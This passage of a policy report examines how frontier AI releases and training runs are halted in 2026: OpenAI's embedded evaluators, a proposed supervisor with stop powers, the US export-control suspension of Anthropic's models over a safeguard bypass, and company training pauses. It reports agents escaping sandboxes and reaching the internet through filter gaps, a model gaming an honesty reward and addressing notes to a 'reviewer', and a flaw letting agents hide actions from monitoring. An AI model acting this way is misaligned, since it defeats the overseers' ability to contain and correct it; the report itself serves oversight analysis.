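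Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified at the trial that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety board (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, 2026). Musk's lawyer made a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo (Piedmont Exedra). The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026), and the accusation against Altman remains unproven.

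The episode in India shows that any internal reviewer might be bypassed. The board could approve or refuse a model, but Microsoft already had the model and could put it into a product without asking. OpenAI's present committee is backed by a contract and two attorneys general, which should make it harder to bypass. It still has to learn that a launch is coming, and the chair's right to attend the company's board meetings may help with that.

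### Embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for Apollo are the best documented. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. The team will have access to unreleased models, copies saved during training, training data and records of suspicious behaviour.

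Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell the team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

This falls short of the employee-like access that Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff. None can read the company's internal messages. If approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for such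 evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

None of these terms lets an evaluator delay a launch. Apollo's findings could still lead to a delay if managers or the committee acted on them, and the committee in particular could benefit from information that doesn't come from the company's own employees. But a four-month study may finish too late for a model that OpenAI wants to release next month.

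OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* describes the accord as a promise to "self-police" AI development. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor can examine and report, but what the committee can stop presumably depends on how much authority each board gives it. OpenAI's committee can hold a release, but another company could create one that only reads the auditor's report. The government would have no obvious remedy in that case, because the accord is voluntary.

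### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues want to turn the embedded evaluator into a supervisor. They draw on bank supervision, which Amodei also cited when he proposed embedded evaluators, but they argue that his plan leaves out what makes it work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who displeases it, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally to action, such as freezing a product.

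Under the proposal, all participating companies would pay into a shared fund, and an independent body would pay the embedded teams from it, so that no company paid its own examiners. A team that found a problem would take it first to a named senior person at the company, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

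This person could stop only a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of capability;
- allowing autonomous agents to operate outside a sandbox, the closed environment in which a company tests them.

In the opening example, the supervisor could have held the model if it was above the capability level. The company would know beforehand which decisions the supervisor could interrupt, and a manager who ignored a warning would know where that warning went next.

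The list fits the summer's incident less well, although the third item refers to it. The agents escaped their sandbox during a test that was meant to be closed, and nobody at OpenAI had decided to let them out. The supervisor would have needed authority to suspend the test while it was under way, or at least to prevent OpenAI from resuming it on 7 July. The third item, read broadly, might cover the power to prevent a restart, but the contract would be better if it stated that power explicitly.

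Rosenbacke and colleagues raise the main objection to their own plan, which is that a contract binds only those who sign it. A company that would lose years of work to a halt could withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere. They conclude that contracts can build expertise while legislators write a law, but that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need legislation. They also want the stops to take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that the first company to accept a supervisor doesn't fall behind the rest. But a few companies could then block the scheme by not signing.

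Companies may agree to give outside evaluators less access than they promised. Altman endorsed employee-like access for evaluators in September, but by November OpenAI had signed terms that kept them out of its internal messages. An agreement that let evaluators stop a release would require OpenAI to give up far more.

Banking offers a more hopeful precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, banks in New York formed a clearing house that examined its members and could suspend or expel them. No statute authorized it, but expulsion was presumably a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to do business. AI companies have no comparable body that they depend on in this way. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could apply similar pressure by refusing to deal with an unsupervised company. But many of them profit from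 the company's growth and might not insist on supervision.

The agreement between OpenAI and California suggests another way to bind a reluctant company. When a company needs something from public officials, they can obtain a binding contract without a new law. OpenAI accepted conditions on its committee when it needed two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring, and it cannot now end the memorandum without California's consent. Such an opportunity may come only once, and this one produced conditions for only one company. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier, which may test those conditions. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale.

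## The United States government's suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models for nearly three weeks. It had no AI law to act under, so it used export controls. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that relied on companies to cooperate with reviews of new models.

### Executive Order 14409

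The order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for showing powerful models to the government. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects secret government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on classified tests of a model's ability to attack or defend computers.

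A participating company gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the company and officials choose together. The partners might include banks or utilities, which could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The 30 days come before this first, limited release, so the public may have to wait longer.

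The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May allowed up to 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, he rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Some in the industry had asked for 14 days. Even 90 days would not have let officials delay a model's release, because the framework is voluntary and the order expressly refuses to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order would give the NSA no means of stopping a launch, even if it found something alarming beforehand.

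### The events of 9 to 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. Anthropic later claimed that the government had explicitly approved it.

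Two days after the launch, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. At least five other companies also called officials. Relations between Anthropic and the White House were already strained. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier because an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without needing a threat.

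Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic got. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, demanded the removal of both models within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. According to Digital Today, Politico reported that officials had asked for a voluntary withdrawal within 24 hours and that Anthropic had refused. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

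The directive from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. The directive did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

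The order was therefore a poor fit for the danger that prompted it. An American criminal could have exploited the same weakness as a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Americans would have kept access to Fable 5 with the weakness unrepaired. The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported weakness was in Fable 5's safeguards, so organisations that Anthropic had already vetted lost a defensive tool.

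### The dispute over the evidence

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The two sides disagreed about how much this would help a real attacker.

That evening, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company complained that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It warned that if a narrow bypass were reason enough to recall a model, no frontier company could release anything, since nobody knows how to build safeguards that never fail.

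Anthropic later ran a fuller comparison. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension protected almost nobody from this technique, because an attacker could have used another product. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents.

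Sacks made the government's case publicly, saying that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He said officials had asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it, and had used export controls only when the company refused. Another official told Axios that the government didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the level of Mythos.

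Anthropic was describing what this bypass had released, while the official was talking about what the model could do if its safeguards failed more completely. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Someone who accepted that assessment could reasonably treat a small failure as a warning of a larger one. But the government then needed evidence that a larger failure was likely, and it disclosed none. Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities.

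Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision before a House committee in July. He runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the repaired safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, though they may have reached that view only after the order. No evaluation has been published, so people outside the government cannot tell what officials knew on 12 June.

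### Why export law was available

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau privately tell a single company that a certain export now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Kessler, they also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. These features make the letters useful in an emergency, but they also remove most opportunities for anyone to question the evidence.

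The letter cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against diversion to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person.

It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export, since the weights never leave Anthropic's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that remote access to cloud software fell outside export controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter was public, considered the legal theory at least plausible,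 since an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, replies that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which let American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use the model again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, after 19 days, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access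 to Mythos 5.

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft scale has four criteria:

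- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to make use of it;
- how easily other people could discover it.

Judging by Anthropic's own test results, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, officials could have said what score justified a suspension, and Anthropic would have known what to fix.

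In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for his criteria for ending the suspension, his timetable and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Two of the signatories, Lieu and Obernolte, introduced their own bills on emergency orders the following month.

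Some officials seem to have wanted more than a technical fix. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if perfect safeguards were impossible, the solution might be a change of attitude at Anthropic. Officials also resented the company's choice of an outside expert whom they considered a "radical Democrat". These anonymous remarks don't show what finally persuaded Lutnick. But because he had published no conditions, Anthropic could not assume that fixing the model would be enough.

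### The delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials what the models could do, and they had asked for a limited release. In an announcement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability. The public got access on 9 July.

Perez says that OpenAI complied under protest, and traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024. No official issued an order or threatened a penalty. The hold was only partial, since the selected partners could use the models from the start. OpenAI lost 13 days of general sales, but no customer lost a product it already relied on, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access without warning to a model they had built into their work.

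Still, OpenAI agreed to the request while Fable 5 was offline. In July, Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the route set out in the executive order. De Mooy thinks the companies probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying. On that view, the order against Anthropic made companies more likely to agree to the government's later requests, so the government did not need to send a second letter.

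A staged release also gives officials influence over who benefits. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have early access and complains that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. A small security firm left off the list may have to compete for two weeks against rivals with a better model.

### How the two halts were designed

Neither halt had the terms that would let a company predict its length or contest it:

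| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The Secretary of Commerce, after pressure from the White House | No legal holder; the administration asked and OpenAI agreed |
| Object | Use by foreign nationals, and in practice all use | Release beyond selected partners |
| Trigger | A reported bypass; in law, the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Concern about cyber capabilities, with no published threshold |
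| Duration | No limit; 19 days for Fable 5 | No published limit; 13 days |
| Default at expiry | None; the models stayed offline until Commerce acted | None |
| Ending | A new government evaluation after a repair, with no criteria set beforehand | General release, on terms that neither side published |
| Review | Possible in court | No order to challenge |

The informal hold on GPT-5.6 did less damage but was harder to contest. In Anthropic's case, Lutnick had signed a letter, so members of Congress could question him about it and a court could examine his authority. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the directive. An OpenAI customer who objected to the delay would have struggled to bring a similar case, because the decision was formally OpenAI's.

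The difference between the stated legal basis and the practical concern also made the Anthropic suspension harder to end. A better classifier reduces the chance that any user will get dangerous help, but it does little to show whether a foreign intelligence service is among the users. Lutnick nonetheless cited diversion risk when he withdrew the controls, so other companies could not learn from his explanation how good their safeguards would have to be.

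### Emergency action or unbounded discretion

The government had some reason to act quickly. A company with a large stake in Anthropic had reported a weakness in the safeguards of an unusually capable model, and Anthropic would not take the model down while officials investigated. Unlike an attack, a suspension could be reversed later. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi, a critic of the order, still thinks that the White House needs the power to take a model offline in an emergency, that it deserves some deference when it does, and that Anthropic should have complied with the first request. He also concludes from later information that there had been no real jailbreak.

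Urgency justifies the first days of the suspension better than the remaining weeks. Anthropic had read the report by the evening of 12 June. Within days, government testers could have tried the same technique on other models and either published the result or told the company what more they needed. If they ran such tests or told the company what they needed, they did not tell Congress or the public at the time.

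Critics object mainly to how much the government could decide without explaining itself. Rozenshtein describes the directive as a letter without standards, based on disputed facts and personal conflicts. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight complains that the White House turned to the "fastest and least answerable instrument it had" just after choosing a voluntary framework. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was effectively a licensing regime. An official seemed to confirm this when he said any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

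Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon added to the suspicion. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting this in court. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the June order, though a White House official said the disputes were unrelated. In August, a federal judge ruled that the blacklisting was unlawful and rejected what she called an "empty invocation of national security", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her ruling concerned a different measure by a different department, so it is not evidence that Lutnick acted out of spite, but it does show why a company might want written reasons before accepting that an order is about safety.

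Officials may have been right to want Fable 5 offline on 12 June and still have had too much discretion over when it came back. Even Anthropic accepted the need for a power to suspend models, and Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models two days before the letter arrived, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

### The secret framework and the Super Intelligence Force

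The framework promised in Executive Order 14409 was due at the beginning of August. De Mooy reports that by 5 August the White House had said it would keep the framework secret. There are good reasons to classify the tests, since publishing them could help attackers and would let companies train their models to pass. But secrecy also hides the rules that companies and customers need to know, such as which abilities bring a model under review and how long the review may last.

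De Mooy points out that export controls have long let the government publish its thresholds while keeping its assessment methods classified. For encryption, it published the key length above which a product needed a licence. She proposes the same for AI, with annual public figures on how many models officials reviewed and how long the reviews took. The administration, however, has reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. As long as the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model is late because the government held it or because of an ordinary engineering delay.

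On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The head of the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive, is not among them.

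According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force will review how agencies learn of breaches, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend better ways to respond, including under existing government powers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force had begun work by 16 October and told AI companies to report incidents. The announcement does not give the Force its own authority to halt a model. The Force's main product will be a report on AI's risks and the government's role, due within 120 days, in February 2027.

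Clayton is unlikely to use that report to ask for a general power to delay models. Before his appointment he rejected a pause in developing advanced models and argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could address AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws work mainly after someone has been hurt. If the Force recommends nothing more, a private letter from the Commerce Department will remain the government's quickest way to stop a model. The next company to receive one may know as little as Anthropic did about how to get the suspension lifted.

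## Halting a training run compared with halting a release

A company can stop or restart a training run without anyone outside knowing, whereas customers noticed at once when Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June 2026. For a public authority trying to halt a run, this lack of visibility is a bigger obstacle than the technical work of pausing it, which companies already know how to do and did several times in 2026.

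### How a company pauses a run

To pause a training run, engineers save a checkpoint and stop the job. The checkpoint records the model's weights and the run's place in the training data, so they can later load it onto a suitable cluster of chips and resume training. If they have to stop without warning, they lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. Pausing reinforcement learning is messier because the model may be halfway through thousands of practice tasks, some of which will have to start again.

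Pausing a training run doesn't remove the faults a model has already learned. In February 2026, Anthropic's engineers noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code on tasks that had no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had picked up these habits, and changed the training tasks.

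A halt in training makes the company lose time on its chips and perhaps discard some work, but it doesn't lose the model. If a release is held instead, the chips are free for other work, but the company loses sales and customers go without whatever the model would have done for them.

### The cost of idle chips

OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Suppose a company rents 100,000 such chips at $3 an hour each, an assumed price, since real prices depend on the chip and the contract. An idle hour would then cost $300,000, and an idle fortnight (336 hours) would cost about $101 million. The fortnight would cost $67 million at $2 an hour and $168 million at $5.

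The company would probably lose less than this on hardware, because it can reassign chips to customers, smaller experiments or safety tests. If it found equally useful work for three quarters of them, the two-week halt would cost about $25 million. This estimate leaves out salaries and any lead the company loses to competitors, which may worry its managers more than the rent.

The safeguards that a company adds during a pause can use more computing than the pause leaves idle. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. If the whole cluster in the example did monitored work, the monitoring would use as much computing in ten weeks as was lost in the idle fortnight. A company might therefore object more to the conditions for restarting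 than to the halt.

A developer that pauses its largest run can also continue much of its other work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI continued smaller runs, other research and work on customer products while it paused its largest run in August. Unless the order forbids it, staff can also keep using finished models, including to design the next one. A halt in training may therefore fail to stop internal deployment, as a hold on release does.

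### Making a run visible from outside

Outsiders learned about most of the pauses in 2026 only when the companies chose to announce them. On 19 August, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as publicly diverging. OpenAI had paused some training, whereas Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Judging by the dates, that pause was probably under way when Axios published its article.

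An authority that cannot monitor a training run doesn't know when to intervene and cannot check whether the company has obeyed. One answer is to track the computing hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues proposed a global "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (September 2025). This system would temporarily stop training above a set amount of computation. They prefer a compute threshold to tests of dangerous abilities because a company can count operations, while a test cannot find a danger that nobody has thought to look for.

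Regulatory proposals commonly use figures of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of that size working at full speed would reach the first figure in about 28 hours. An authority that first heard of the run when it started would have about a day to act, so it would need to know about the cluster beforehand.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would provide that knowledge through a global registry of advanced chips, with records of each change of owner and checks on where the chips are after sale. Sellers of computing power would have to identify their customers, as banks do. If a little-known company rented 50,000 chips from a cloud provider, the provider would know who was renting them and the registry would show where they were, so an inspector could ask what they were for.

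The proposal also includes controls in the chips. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip would stop working after a certain amount of use unless its owner obtained a new licence. Officials could halt a run by withholding renewal, without sending anyone to the data centre. But the chips would also stop if officials were slow to renew a licence, so the scheme would work as a form of prior approval. By the proposal's own account, some of the hardware controls are not ready for use.

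Records of chips are also better evidence of what a company could do than of what it is doing. The same 100,000 chips might be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but an inspector would probably need the company's own logs to confirm what they are used for. Perez proposes giving supervisors enforceable access to such evidence and emergency authority to order a stop at the infrastructure level.

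Better training methods weaken any fixed threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in three years, well below the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to lower the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computation. The panel would rely on broad tests of ability, so the scheme would still require testing. The proposal includes a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

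Distributed training causes a different problem, because a company could divide a run among several sites, each too small to attract attention. Slow connections between sites make this harder, though researchers keep finding ways to send less data between them. A registry could add up all the chips one company controls, but this would be hard if the company rented them through several other companies.

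The size of a run is also a poor guide to the kind of failure that alarmed the companies in 2026. In September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet through a gap in the company's network filters. A much smaller run could have had the same gap. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the company has asked California to amend SB 53 to require companies to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing. Such a rule would address the problem more directly than a size threshold, although each company would still be monitoring itself.

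### The training pauses of 2026

The public record of the 2026 pauses comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is the fullest later account of its first pause. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October after its second pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

| | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, August |
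|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The company, partly under its own safety policy | The company | The company |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run; Astra work that fell short of new security rules | The affected run, then all training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models |
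| What continued | Smaller runs, other research and customer products | Work outside that scope, such as on less capable models | Lower-risk training |
| How long | Two weeks for the main pause; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days from the first stop | Several weeks for most of it; some still paused on 31 August |
| What allowed a restart | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment requirements | Repairs after break-out tests, tighter network limits and better shutdown systems | A new classifier that blocks escape attempts, and manual review of some tasks |

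OpenAI said it first paused because of the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities. The company's Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that level, Forlini reports. On 7 August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but some training and testing continued under those rules. The policy gave OpenAI a reason to pause, but the company itself decided how much development had to stop, and its announcement doesn't name the person or committee who made that decision.

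The September pause is a better test of how quickly a company can act. Under procedures OpenAI had announced in August, staff who received the most serious kind of alert were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 20 September, an agent whose searches had failed used the gap in the filters to send questions to an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. They had full access to the system and full authority to switch it off. An outside official would probably have taken longer, since they would first have to learn of the alert.

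OpenAI later extended the pause to its other advanced models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the extension to 25 September. If that date is right, most of the work stopped for only about six days. OpenAI permanently abandoned training of the affected model.

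OpenAI had said it would restart the rest only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing its defences further. It seems to have taken the testing seriously. Teams of its own agents tried to break out of the research systems and found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI then fixed those flaws. However, OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the conditions. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

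Anthropic's August pause was narrower and covered only the riskier reinforcement learning environments. An environment is a practice task with its tools and scorer. Anthropic had taken a similar step in April, when it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month while staff checked them. Staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments, such as tasks that rewarded cheating, and put the faulty ones back into use only after repairing them. This is good evidence that a delay can be useful when people spend it looking for faults. However, reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings and left faulty tasks in training.

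### Whether an outside body could order the same thing

These pauses show that a company can suspend frontier training for days or weeks and then resume it. They are weak evidence that a company would obey an outside order to stop, because OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop, when to stop it and when the repairs were good enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic also distinguishes a company's own decisions to slow down from a system for the whole field, which it wants as soon as possible.

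Companies' written promises would give an outside body little to enforce. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left unclear who had the final say. Some companies have since revised their policies. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own policy, but Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Even the maximum fine for a violation would be about 1 per cent of the cost of the idle fortnight in the example above.

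An official with the power to halt training would have to decide how much to stop. An order to shut down an entire cluster is fairly easy to check, since the site would use far less electricity, but it would stop harmless work and perhaps safety research. An order like Anthropic's, covering only high-risk training environments, would interrupt far less of this work, but the official would have to know which of the company's many environments were risky and confirm that none of those was still running. Embedded evaluators could help with both if they had access to the training systems. A hold on a release is easier to enforce because the official can name the model and check whether customers can use it.

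### The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974 and 1975

Biologists have also halted research before it produced anything to release. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

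The rest of the field could continue during the moratorium. Berg's group asked only that researchers think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. The group was working for the US National Academy of Sciences, but its moratorium had no procedure for granting exemptions and no penalty for violations.

In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions matched to each experiment's risk. Some experiments, for example, would use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The scientists continued to defer the most dangerous work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the approach into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

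No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium, but nobody was inspecting laboratories. Scientists had a practical reason to comply, because they build careers by publishing results, and a paper on a forbidden experiment would have exposed its author. An AI company can profit from a training run without publishing anything about it.

In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing rival laboratories to clone the gene for insulin, a valuable medicine. They used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified under its guidelines. Frontier AI training resembles that race more than the research of 1974, so the success of that year's moratorium is weak evidence that AI companies would keep a voluntary one.

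### The gain-of-function funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The second halt in biology came in October 2014. After safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give a virus new or stronger abilities. The pause covered projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. The government asked researchers who already had federal funding for such work or got money elsewhere to stop voluntarily.

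Studies of naturally occurring viruses could generally continue. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them go ahead.

The pause lasted more than three years, much longer than the recombinant DNA moratorium. During that time, the government commissioned a study of risks and benefits and took advice from an expert board. In December 2017 it replaced the halt on a whole category of research with a framework under which a federal panel reviews individual proposals likely to create especially dangerous viruses before the NIH funds them.

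The NIH could enforce the pause on its own grants by withholding money, but it still had to decide which experiments the pause covered. The best-known dispute concerns EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. In 2016 the NIH decided that the planned experiments fell outside the pause, but it required the researchers to stop and report the result if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The NIH relied on the researchers to tell it when a virus had exceeded that limit. In 2021 it said that this had unexpectedly happened in one experiment and that EcoHealth had not reported it promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

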